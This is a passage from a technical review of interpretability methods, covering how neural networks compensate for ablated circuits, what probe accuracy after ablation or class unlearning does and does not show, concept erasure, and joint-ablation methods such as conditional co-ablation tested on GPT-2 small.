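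Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contribution at ½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. A line would not have fitted a unit that switched on suddenly so well. The size of the gain also correlated with how closely the core's output weights matched the later direction's input weights (rank correlation 0.73), as expected if the coupling is built into the model.

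In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Seven of them followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. The two figures come from different interventions. Removing a signal usually shortens the residual stream, but replacing it with its opposite need not.

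There is good evidence that these later units respond gradually, but it doesn't show that networks lack backups. The output of the toy backup B = relu(*x* − A) also changes linearly with A. With *x* = 4, B outputs 0, 2 and 4 when A is 4, 2 and 0, so it still replaces A completely. A unit can look dormant in the intact model because its own contribution and its coupling cancel at a dose of 1. The dose account explains how such a unit becomes active, but a researcher who deletes A will still underestimate what A contributed.

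The figure of 68 out of 81 is also a share of selected directions, not of all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions with readable links to truth and falsehood, and they say the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to that selection. Apart from the check on GPT-2 small, they studied one true-or-false task at one position in the text. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law covers only the range between the two natural values. Many zero ablations fall outside that range.

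### What vision experiments have yet to test

The evidence for the dose law comes only from language models. The MambaVision and CLIP experiments don't test it, because neither varied the strength of a signal in steps and measured how particular later units responded. They also didn't identify a backup head or measure how much of the repair came from layer normalisation.

Opposition between layers may also be less common in vision transformers. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's output, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2. They cite earlier work on vision transformers that found positive similarities, meaning that layers tend to reinforce each other. If so, deleting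 a layer from a vision transformer would remove less opposition between layers.

However, an average over whole layers can hide individual opposing components. GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern, yet GPT-2 small contains the negative name movers. Vision networks may also contain opposing components, since Viespoli and Nanni harmed DINOv2 more by deleting ten attention blocks than by deleting ten whole layers.

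The language-model measurements would work on a vision transformer with few changes, because its heads and MLP blocks also add their outputs to a residual stream. A researcher could record every later unit's direct effect on the "sports car" logit before and after ablating a wheel circuit, once with the normalisation free to change and once with it fixed at its value in the intact network. To vary the strength of the ablation, she could use a photograph of a car and a copy with the car removed, as Żukowska and colleagues did for resample ablation, and set the circuit's output at several points between its values on the two images. A standard ResNet would need more care, because it applies a ReLU after each block's addition, so the later contributions no longer simply add up.

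## What it means when a concept can still be decoded after ablation

Measuring how every later unit responds to an ablation takes a lot of work, and a linear probe can look like a shortcut. Suppose a researcher ablates the wheel circuit in a classifier and finds that the classifier still recognises sports cars. She then trains a probe on a later layer, and it distinguishes photographs with wheels from those without 90% of the time. She concludes that the information about wheels survived the ablation, and therefore that the network has a backup for its wheel circuit.

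A concept's residual decodability is the accuracy that a probe reaches after the ablation. If this accuracy is well above chance on new images, the layer does contain information about wheels, so her first conclusion is right. Her second conclusion doesn't follow, because a probe can decode a signal that no later layer uses.

### Old probe, new probe and output

The researcher can check for the wheel signal by reusing a probe trained on the intact network, by training a new probe on the ablated network, or by looking at the network's own output. These methods can give different results.

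In an invented example, a layer has two units. On images with wheels, unit 1 outputs 4 and unit 2 outputs 2, and both output 0 on all other images. The car logit equals unit 1's output, and the rest of the network doesn't use unit 2. A probe trained on the intact layer computes the score 0.2 × unit 1 + 0.1 × unit 2 and predicts a wheel if the score is above 0.5. A researcher then zero-ablates unit 1.

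| Measurement | Image with wheels | Image without | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe, before ablation | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Old probe, after ablation | 0.2 | 0 | No, both are below 0.5 |
| New probe (0.5 × unit 2), after ablation | 1.0 | 0 | Yes |
| Car logit, before ablation | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Car logit, after ablation | 0 | 0 | No |

The new probe has perfect accuracy, but the network has lost the distinction completely. The network's later layers are more like the old probe, because their weights were learned before the ablation. A new probe learns its weights afterwards, which is a small version of the retraining that ablation experiments are meant to avoid. The old probe isn't a reliable stand-in for the network either. If it had put all its weight on unit 2, its accuracy would have stayed perfect while the car logit fell to 0.

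The probe's location also matters. Ablation doesn't change the result of a probe on a layer before the ablated units. In a residual network, even a probe on a much later layer may read early features that skip connections carried past the circuit.

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove in *Erased, but Not Gone* that a probe can detect a signal that has no effect on the output. They take a vector *z* that the last layer's weights *W* map to zero (*Wz* = 0) and add it to the features of every image of one class. This leaves every logit unchanged, but a probe can detect the change from a weighted sum of the features. Real classifiers have many such vectors. For example, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 maps 512 features to ten logits, so the features can vary in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit.

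### Networks that have unlearned a class

Research on class unlearning offers many examples of vision networks that stop outputting a class even though it can still be decoded from their activations. Class unlearning aims to make a trained classifier stop recognising one class, the forgotten class, without reducing its accuracy on the others. Retraining from scratch without that class would do this, but it takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for less compute-intensive ways to change the existing network.

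These methods alter the network's weights, usually by further training, instead of ablating a circuit, and they don't start from a hypothesis about which units recognise the class. Their results can't show that any circuit has a backup, but they do show how strong high decodability is as evidence.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, tested seven unlearning methods on ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny ImageNet. After one method, further training on the other classes alone, the CIFAR-10 network still recognised 48% of images of the forgotten class. The other six methods reduced this to between 0% and 4% on all three datasets. They then froze each network's features and trained a linear probe on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class, averaged over several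 choices of class.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| SVD | 61.8% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 56.0% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 61.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% | 46.4% |

The random-label method trains the network on images of the forgotten class with wrong labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for that class. After either method, the CIFAR-10 network never classified images of the forgotten class correctly, yet a probe could decode the class almost as well as from the original network. SVD is the closest of the six methods to an ablation, because it suppresses directions associated with the class and involves no training. It left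 the least class information for a probe to decode on CIFAR-10, but left almost all of it on Tiny ImageNet.

Gao and colleagues explain the gap by looking at the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around an average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards it. After unlearning, this remained largely true of the other classes, but the weights for the forgotten class no longer matched its average. They also applied the unlearning methods to the last layer alone, which left the features unchanged. With random labels, this reduced accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, while accuracy on the other classes was 93.4%, slightly higher than when the whole network changed.

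Here the network loses the weights that read the signal, but the signal stays in place, whereas in the two-unit example the ablation removed the signal that the network used and left one that it did not use. A new probe succeeds in both cases because it has its own weights for reading the signal that remains.

The same result can occur without changing the last layer. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) froze the last layer and the last group of convolutional layers of a ResNet-18 and trained only the earlier layers. The network still stopped recognising the class, but the class remained linearly separable from the others.

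### Reading a class that the network never learned

The networks in the last row of the table never trained on the forgotten class, so they can't have kept anything from it. A probe could still decode the class 77% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100.

This is probably because features learned for one class are useful for others. A network trained on birds, ships and trucks has detectors for wings, metal surfaces and blue backgrounds. A probe trained on labelled photographs of airplanes can combine these into an airplane detector that the network itself didn't contain.

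On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy after SCRUB is 74.8%, slightly below the baseline from a network that never learned the class, so it does not show that SCRUB failed to forget. The random-label network is about 15 points above the baseline, so it probably did keep something. On CIFAR-100, all six methods and the original network are below the baseline. The original network's result may be noise, since Gao and colleagues tested only five classes there, and that network's results had a standard deviation of 12 points between classes.

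The baseline also depends on how much of the data the retrained network never saw. When Gao and colleagues removed 20 of the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes at once, the probe could correctly classify only 30% of the images in those classes from a retrained network, but 55% to 61% from the five unlearned networks whose own accuracy on those classes was below 10%. That gap is much better evidence of leftover information than the higher probe accuracies on CIFAR-100.

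Yong and colleagues ran a similar probe on CIFAR-10 and got a baseline of 45%, compared with 77% in the other study. For the two methods both studies tested, the results differ from each study's baseline by similar amounts, so the papers disagree less than they first appear to about how much a probe can recover from a retrained network.

| Network | Probe accuracy, Gao and colleagues | Difference from baseline | Probe accuracy, Yong and colleagues | Difference from baseline |
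|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | | 45.1% | |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | −2.6 | 46.0% | +0.9 |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | +7.9 | 54.2% | +9.0 |

The UNSIR result is weaker than it looks, because UNSIR badly damaged the network in the second study, leaving it with 28% accuracy on the classes it was supposed to keep. Still, someone comparing the raw accuracies would think SCRUB erased far more in one study than in the other.

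The choice of class is unlikely to explain the different baselines, because Gao and colleagues' baseline had a standard deviation of less than 5 points across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Yong and colleagues trained their probe for only ten passes through the data, which may not have been enough to learn a class whose features the network had never clustered. Their networks also started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, but I expect that to make an unfamiliar class easier to decode.

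Four other methods in their study did leave a lot of information about the forgotten class. The networks' own accuracy on that class was 0.02% or less, but the probe identified it 70% to 83% of the time, 25 to 38 points above the baseline. The highest figure came from POUR-P, which was designed to remove the class from the features themselves.

For some networks the baseline is so high that a probe can hardly detect anything above it. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) reports probe accuracies of 91.5% to 97.4% for ViT-B/16 networks retrained without one CIFAR-10 class. A transformer this accurate on CIFAR-10 was probably pretrained on a larger dataset, which may have included classes such as airplanes and dogs. The ViTs that Gao and colleagues tested started from ImageNet weights even in the retrained condition, so a network "retrained without the class"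 may still have been trained on such objects earlier.

### What the baseline means for an ablated circuit

Suppose a probe for wheels is 95% accurate in the intact network and 80% accurate after the researcher ablates the wheel circuit. If the same probe reached 50% on a network that had never learned about wheels, the 30-point difference would be a reason to look for a second wheel detector. If it reached 78%, general-purpose features could explain nearly all of the accuracy that remains after ablation.

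This baseline is harder to get for wheels than for a class. ImageNet has no single label for wheels that a researcher could leave out, and photographs of cars, bicycles and trains all contain them. She could train a network only on photographs without wheels, but it would also fail to learn many other features of vehicles. An untrained network gives a lower bound, since a probe on it can use only the image information that random filters preserve. Habbati and colleagues used both kinds of baseline. Using a method based on the average features of example images, they recovered the forgotten class on CIFAR-10 about 52 percentage points more often from unlearned networks than from retrained ones. On CIFAR-100, the two were about equal.

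A researcher should also ablate the same number of random units and train a probe on the remaining units. If the wheel probe does equally well after either ablation, the proposed circuit wasn't particularly important for carrying the concept at that layer.

Even if the probe's score only matches the baseline, the network may still have a backup, because it might recognise cars from the same general-purpose features that the probe uses. The baseline comparison shows whether the probe's remaining accuracy requires a leftover wheel detector, but not whether the network uses the features the probe found.

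### How easily the network can use the information again

A probe learns from labelled images, so some of its success comes from the labels. Dehghani and colleagues tried to recover a forgotten class without any images. They fed random vectors to the network's last layer and recorded the class it assigned to each one and its confidence. They kept the assigned class for the vectors with the highest confidence scores and relabelled those with the lowest as the forgotten class. They then retrained the last layer on these vectors and tested the network on real photographs.

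The table compares this with an ordinary linear probe for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10. The figures are averages over the ten choices of forgotten class.

| Network | Probe accuracy on the class | Accuracy after retraining on random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 93.7% | 12.4% |
| SCRUB | 92.8% | 7.1% |
| Random labels | 97.5% | 98.7% |

A probe could read the class from all three networks, and its scores differed by less than 5 points. But only the network unlearned with random labels could be made to recognise the class again without examples. From the probe results alone, a researcher might think the three networks had kept about the same amount of information about the class.

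Yong and colleagues found another mismatch when they retrained whole networks on five images of the forgotten class. The class was harder to relearn in the type of network where it had been easier to decode. Seven of ten networks that had never learned the class reached 90% accuracy on new images of it, after 44 to 48 passes through the training images. Networks made to forget the class with a method called Amnesiac did not reach 90% in any of three runs, although a probe had decoded the class from such a network 75% of the time, against 45% for a network that had never learned it.

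Both experiments retrain at least part of the network, so they measure how readily the network could start using the information, not whether it already has a backup.

### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Instead of ablating a chosen set of units, a researcher can remove every direction from which a linear probe can read the concept. This is linear concept erasure, and one way to do it is iterative nullspace projection. She trains a probe with weights *w*, removes the component of each activation vector *x* along *w*, and repeats this with a new probe until accuracy falls to chance:

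$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

In the two-unit example, the first probe had the weights (0.2, 0.1), and an image with wheels gave the activations (4, 2). These point in the same direction, so one round turns (4, 2) into (0, 0), removing the signal from both units. A real layer usually needs more rounds because a probe also uses its weights to cancel noise, so the weights may not point along the wheel signal. Each round removes another direction, along with anything else the network stored there.

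A method called LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) does this in one step. It relies on the fact that if images with and without wheels have the same average activations, a linear probe trained in the usual way can do no better than give every image the same score. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula is

$$x' = x - \delta\, \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

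where δ is the difference between the two averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary together. Of all the linear corrections that make the two averages equal, this one changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance.

Equal averages don't remove everything. Suppose that after the erasure, images with wheels give (1, 1) or (−1, −1) equally often, and images without give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so training a linear probe gets nowhere. But two ReLU units can compute

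$$\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{relu}(-x_1 - x_2)$$

which is 2 for every image with wheels and 0 for every image without. A nonlinear probe could learn this, and a later layer of the network might already do something similar. Later layers could also detect wheels afresh from edges and textures that the erasure left alone. So a network may go on using a concept after its linear decodability at one layer has dropped to chance.

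Erasure can also remove too much. If most of the photographs with wheels also show a road, the difference between the two averages includes the road. Erasing that difference may lower the car logit even if the network never used the remaining wheel signal.

### Ablating what the probe found

To find out whether the network uses a signal that is still decodable, a researcher has to remove that signal as well and measure the output again. We can add a third unit to the earlier layer, where unit 2 carries a wheel signal, and have it output 4 when it detects a car body. In each of the networks below, ablating unit 1 leaves the car logit at 4, and a new probe can still read wheels perfectly from unit 2.

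| Car logit | Without unit 1 | Without units 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| max(unit 1, 2 × unit 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Body unit only | 4 | 4 |
| max(unit 1, body unit) | 4 | 4 |

Only the first network uses the signal that the probe found. In the second, the null result and the successful probe are unrelated, because the network recognises cars by their bodies and uses neither wheel signal. In the third, the backup for unit 1 is the body unit, which a researcher who looked only for wheels would miss.

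With the circuit already ablated, she should do a second ablation that removes the decodable direction, and measure the drop in margin rather than accuracy. She should compare this drop with the one from removing a random direction of the same size, as in the controls Kousar and Zia used for MambaVision. If the margin falls much further than in the control, and the images differ in little besides their wheels, the network was using the wheel signal that the probe read.

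## Joint ablation: deleting a circuit together with its possible backups

In a joint ablation, a researcher deletes several units at once and compares the damage with the damage from deleting each alone. Removing a decodable signal after ablating the circuit is one example. If one unit backs up another, deleting both should do much more damage than the sum of the damage from each separate deletion.

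### Interactions and Shapley values

Let *d*(A) be the drop in a logit after ablating unit A, *d*(B) the drop after ablating B, and *d*(AB) the drop after ablating both. The interaction between them is

$$I(A,B) = d(AB) - d(A) - d(B)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "sports car" logit is 4.0 in the intact network, 3.8 without A, 3.9 without B and 1.0 without either. The drops are 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, so the interaction is 3.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 2.7. This is also how much B's effect grows once A is gone, since deleting B lowers the logit by 0.1 in the intact network and by 2.8 after A's deletion.

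Deleting A alone lowers the logit by only 0.2 and deleting B alone lowers it by only 0.1, so neither unit seems to matter, but deleting both lowers it by 3.0. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides this joint loss between the units. A unit's Shapley value is the extra loss from deleting it, averaged over every order in which the units could be deleted. Deleting A after B lowers the logit by a further 2.9, so A's Shapley value is the average of 0.2 and 2.9, which is 1.55. Deleting B after A lowers it by a further 2.8, so B's value is 1.45. The two values add up to the joint loss of 3.0.

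Shapley values show that both units matter, but not whether either is a backup. In each of the networks below, deleting both units lowers the car logit from 4 to 0.

| Network | *d*(A) | *d*(B) | *d*(AB) | Interaction | Shapley value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit supplies half | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Either unit suffices | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B is a dormant backup for A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
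| The logit needs both units | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

The interaction separates three of these cases. It can't distinguish a duplicate from a dormant backup, but B's activity after A's deletion can.

### Why logits work better than accuracy

Two units that each supply half of a logit can look like backups for each other when a researcher measures only accuracy, even across a whole test set. Suppose that A and B each add 1 to the margin on all of 100 images, and that the margin is between 0 and 1 on 5 images, between 1 and 2 on 15, and above 2 on 80. Deleting either unit makes the network misclassify 5 images, and deleting both makes it misclassify 20. The interaction is therefore 10 percentage points in accuracy (20 − 5 − 5) but 0 in the margin, where deleting both units has the same effect as the two single deletions added together.

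Logits can also be misleading, because layer normalisation creates interactions between units whose contributions simply add. Suppose the final vector has a component of length 4 towards the correct class and a perpendicular component of length 3, and units A and B each contribute 1 of the 4. After normalisation, the class signal is 0.800 in the intact network, 0.707 without one of the units and 0.555 without both. Deleting one unit lowers the signal by 0.093 and deleting both lowers it by 0.245, which is 0.059 more than the two single losses added together. This interaction is about a quarter of the joint loss, and holding the divisor at its value in the intact network removes it.

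### Too many combinations

A researcher who doesn't know where the backup is could try every combination of units. The 144 heads of a ViT-Base form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If each ablation took ten seconds to evaluate, the pairs would take 29 hours and the triples 56 days. GPT-2 small also has 144 heads, and eight of them are known backup name movers. There are about 3.8 trillion ways to choose eight heads from 144, so any practical search has to skip nearly all of them.

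*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019), an early study, limited the number of possible pairs by using a tiny network. The network read MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy, and its first hidden layer had 20 units, which form only 190 pairs. The researchers deleted pairs of units and took it as a sign of redundancy if this did more damage than the two single deletions added together. With one pair, the network still read more than half of the sixes correctly after losing either unit, but misread them after losing both.

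They measured accuracy, so spare margin could explain this result as well as redundancy could. A joint effect can also exceed the sum of the separate effects without any backup. In another of their pairs, deleting units 5 and 10 separately improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 and 0.45 points, and deleting them together improved it by 5.16 points.

In VGG-19, a much larger ImageNet classifier, Meyes and colleagues deleted groups of filters with similar weights because these are the most likely to be duplicates. For each filter in a layer, they zeroed the filters most similar to it, up to a quarter of the layer. In one layer, zeroing 25% of the filters did hardly more damage than zeroing 10%, and they suggest that other filters or other layers carry the same features. The result would be the same if the layer contributed little. Weight similarity also doesn't help find backups in other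 layers.

### Greedy sets

A greedy search chooses which additional units to delete, one at a time. With the circuit already ablated, the researcher tries deleting each remaining unit, keeps the deletion that lowers the margin most, and repeats. For a four-head circuit in a ViT-Base, choosing eight more heads this way takes 140 + 139 + … + 133 = 1,092 ablations. Zhou and colleagues used a similar search on AlexNet to find the units that mattered most for each class, but they started from the intact network.

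A greedy search fails when either of two backups can fully replace the circuit. If the car logit is max(A, B, C) and A is gone, deleting B alone or C alone changes nothing, so the search can't identify either as a backup. It also selects units that were already important before the circuit's removal, because it ranks units by how much damage their deletion causes, not by how much that damage has grown since the removal.

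### Random joint ablation

Deleting a large random set of units will sometimes remove both a unit and its backup. If each set contains a quarter of the units, this happens about once in 16 trials. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, applied the idea to four transformers for video, each with 384 attention heads. In each of 3,000 trials, they mean-ablated a random quarter of a model's heads and measured the drop in accuracy, *D*. A head's importance is its average drop:

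$$\text{importance}(h) = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{n:\; h \in S_n} D(S_n)$$

Here $S_n$ is the set of heads deleted in trial *n*, and $N_h$ is the number of trials that deleted head *h*, about 750 for each head.

In one of the models, V-JEPA, deleting the top-ranked quarter of the heads lowered accuracy by 34.3 points on a task with ten kinds of action, while deleting the lowest-ranked quarter raised it by 3.9 points. Accuracy fell further, by 43.6 points, when Yang and colleagues deleted the quarter of heads that attend over the shortest distances within a frame, although these heads matched the top-ranked ones only loosely. The test set contained 280 videos, so the 9.3-point difference between the two drops comes from about 26 videos.

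The ranking did not reveal this because removing a random quarter of all the heads removes, on average, only a quarter of the short-range ones, so it does not show the effect of removing most of the short-range heads together.

Yang and colleagues think short-range heads in successive layers pass information along step by step. To test this, they kept only half of the heads, slightly disturbed the centre of the input, and measured the response elsewhere. In the late layers, positions at the edge of the frame responded more strongly with the short-range half than with the long-range half. They also replaced each deleted short-range head's attention with a fixed pattern that depended only on relative position. This recovered 56% of the lost accuracy, compared with 27% for the top-ranked heads, so much of the loss came from removing fairly simple local mixing.

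Heads that pass information along a chain depend on one another, which is different from backing one another up. Yang and colleagues did not compare the loss from joint ablation with the sum of the losses from single ablations, so they did not measure an interaction.

Their accuracy figures also come from a linear probe, which they retrained after every ablation. They needed some classifier because the models had learned from video without class labels. But retraining it means the figures measure how well a new probe can still decode the class after the ablation, and a head can seem unimportant only because that probe has learned to do without it.

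### Averaging over sets of every size

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method, as averaging a unit's effect over many combinations of other units. An exact calculation for 144 heads would cover more than 10^249 orders of deletion, so in practice researchers have to sample some orders at random.

A unit with a duplicate gets credit under the Shapley value because some orders delete the duplicate first. The drawback is that most orders delete a unit only after dozens of others are missing, when the network may barely work. Units that share a job, replace each other or need each other can also all have the same Shapley value, so the researcher still has to measure interactions among the high-scoring units.

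### Searching again after removing the first circuit

Another approach is to remove the circuit and repeat the original circuit search on what remains. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle did this with four language models in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026). The models had to continue phrases such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for a thing. The researchers ranked each model's connections using a gradient calculation and kept the smallest set with a faithfulness of at least 85%. After they deleted those connections and searched again, the best circuit had a faithfulness of about 0.0004 in GPT-2 small and less in the other three models.

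They concluded that the models had no strong backup circuit, but added that the search could miss redundancy spread over many connections. Another reason for caution is that deleting only the 20 highest-ranked connections had already cut faithfulness to between 0.014 and 0.056, leaving almost no behaviour for a backup to explain.

Searching again is more informative after a null result, because something in the remaining network must still be producing the answer. For max(A, B), the first search would return A, and a second search after removing A would return B. But the second search can find only a backup that works without the first circuit's connections. If two wheel detectors take input from the same edge detectors, and the first circuit includes the connections from the image to those edge detectors, removing the circuit disables both wheel detectors.

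### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation for a researcher who knows one circuit and wants to find its backups. It scores every other unit by how much its effect grows once the known circuit is gone:

1. Run the intact network and record its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate unit on its own and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole known circuit and record the new logits.
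4. Keep the circuit ablated, ablate each candidate as well, and record how the logits change from step 3.
5. For each candidate, subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

The size of a change is

$$E(v) = \text{mean}_x \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the change in logit *i* on input *x*, and $p_i$ is the probability that the intact network gives to answer *i*. Subtracting the average means that a change which moves every logit equally counts as zero, as it should, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer.

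Suppose a network has only two classes, gives "car" a probability of 0.8, and changes only its car logit after an ablation. The size of a change *v* is then 0.8 × 0.2 × *v*² = 0.16*v*². In the earlier example, B's effect grew from 0.1 to 2.8, so B scores 1.25. A unit that lowers the logit by 2 whether or not A is present scores 0, although a greedy search might well have picked it.

With a three-head circuit in a 144-head network, the method takes 283 ablations, two for each of the 141 candidates and one for the circuit alone. It deletes all three heads together because deleting them one at a time can miss a backup. Suppose the car logit is max(A₁, A₂, B) and the known circuit is A₁ and A₂. B has no interaction with A₁ alone or with A₂ alone, because the other circuit head still keeps the logit up. B becomes necessary only when both are deleted.

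Gong and colleagues prove that, before the squaring, the growth in a candidate's effect includes the interactions of every order between it and the circuit. For a circuit of two units, this means

$$d(B \mid A_1A_2) - d(B) = I(A_1,B) + I(A_2,B) + I(A_1,A_2,B)$$

where $d(B \mid A_1A_2)$ is the cost of deleting B once the circuit is gone, and the last term is the part of the three units' joint effect that no single unit or pair explains. In the example, the right-hand side is 0 + 0 + 4.

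The method shares one weakness with the greedy search. If the known circuit is A alone and B and C can each replace it, removing either one leaves the other to replace A, so both score 0. The method works best when each backup supplies part of what was lost.

### Why the intact network can hide a dormant backup

A cheaper method would look for backups without removing the circuit. Gong and colleagues prove that some common measurements can't work in general, by constructing a network in which they fail. Its logits are

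$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w$$

The number *q* is 1 when the known circuit is working and 0 when it isn't, *b* is the activity of a backup unit, and *w* is the contribution that favours the correct answer. A second unit, with activity *n*, has no effect on the output. On the input in question, both *b* and *n* are 1.

In the intact network, *q* = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is. The backup and the irrelevant unit have the same activity, deleting either leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient of the output with respect to each is zero. Any score calculated from only these three quantities is therefore the same for both units.

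Removing the circuit sets *q* to 0. The bracket then equals *b*, which is still 1, so the output stays the same. The backup and the irrelevant unit can be distinguished only after this removal, because deleting the backup then removes *w* from the output, while deleting the irrelevant unit still does nothing.

The proof covers only those three measurements, not everything a researcher could learn from an intact network. Tracing the weights would show that the backup connects to the output and the other unit doesn't. Comparing units can also help. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how closely their activity rose and fell with the known circuit's, they found the circuit's backups almost as well as with conditional co-ablation.

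### The test on GPT-2 small

For the main test, Gong and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small. This only lowered the margin between the correct name and the other name from 2.57 to 2.29. They then ranked the remaining 141 heads, including the eight backups that Wang and colleagues had identified.

They judged each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random non-backup head. Random rankings average 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

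| What the ranking uses | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact network | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the name movers' activity in the intact network | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with normalisation held fixed | 0.983 |

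Ranking heads only by their effects after the removal gives 0.758, because heads that were already important before it also rank highly. Subtracting each head's effect before the removal raises the figure to 0.941. Even then, the top eight heads include only four of the eight known backups, so a researcher who treated those eight as the backup circuit would miss four backups and include four other heads.

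The same heads might become important after any strong enough disturbance. To check this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change in output. Removing these sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Like the size-matched controls for MambaVision, this test separates the loss of a particular computation from disturbance in general, and here the computation clearly mattered.

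The benchmark may favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used a similar measurement to identify the backups, looking at heads' direct effects after removing the name movers. Ranking the heads by the change in their direct effects gives 0.971. A separate experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on those labels. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so they could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when eight random heads were held instead, although the random result varied widely.

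The method predicted compensation much less accurately on other circuits. In 12 tests across four groups of heads with different functions, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

All of these tests used language models. The steps would also work on the heads of a ViT, with class logits in place of word logits, but the measure of size might need to change. If a classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8, the factor of 0.16 in the two-class example drops to 0.0099, so images the network classifies confidently would hardly affect the ranking.

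### A group of heads in vision-language models

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) compared single and group ablation in models that take an image and a question and reply in words. They showed the models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked "What color is a strawberry usually?" They analysed only pictures for which a model correctly answered both this question ("red") and a question about the colour of the strawberry in the picture ("blue").

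In each of five models, a small group of heads helped to produce the answer from memory. Zero-ablating the whole group switched 68% to 96% of these answers to the colour in the picture. A follow-up test measured how many of those answers would also switch if just one head from the group were deleted.

| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers that switch without the whole group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
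| Answers that switch without the most important head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's switches that no single head causes | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, about 124 of the 145 answers that switched when the whole group was deleted did not switch when any one head was deleted alone. In PaliGemma 3B, this was true of about 41 of 116 answers, and one head accounted for most of the group's effect. Ablating one head at a time would have badly underestimated the group's effect in Qwen-VL 7B but not in PaliGemma 3B.

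Lietzow and colleagues describe the surviving answers as compensated, but their measurements also fit heads that simply add their contributions. Deleting a single head lowered the margin of the remembered answer by 0.2 to 1.7. As with the MambaVision mixers, the answers may have survived because the margin was large enough to absorb the loss. The researchers did not measure whether the remaining heads changed their output.

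A vision-language model has an image encoder, which resembles an image classifier and turns the picture into vectors, and a language model, which reads those vectors along with the words of the question. Lietzow and colleagues intervened on heads that attend to both image and text, at the position where the model writes its answer. Those heads must be in the language model, since the image encoder never receives the question. The study is therefore evidence about how a language model chooses between a picture and its memory, and it leaves open how redundant the heads of an image encoder are.

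### Restoring a unit instead of deleting it

Deleting a unit during a clean run, such as one on a photograph of a car, tests whether the network can still produce the answer without that unit when everything else works. A researcher can also start from a corrupted run, such as one on the same photograph with the car removed, and restore one unit's output from the clean run. This tests whether the unit can produce the answer when everything else lacks the signal.

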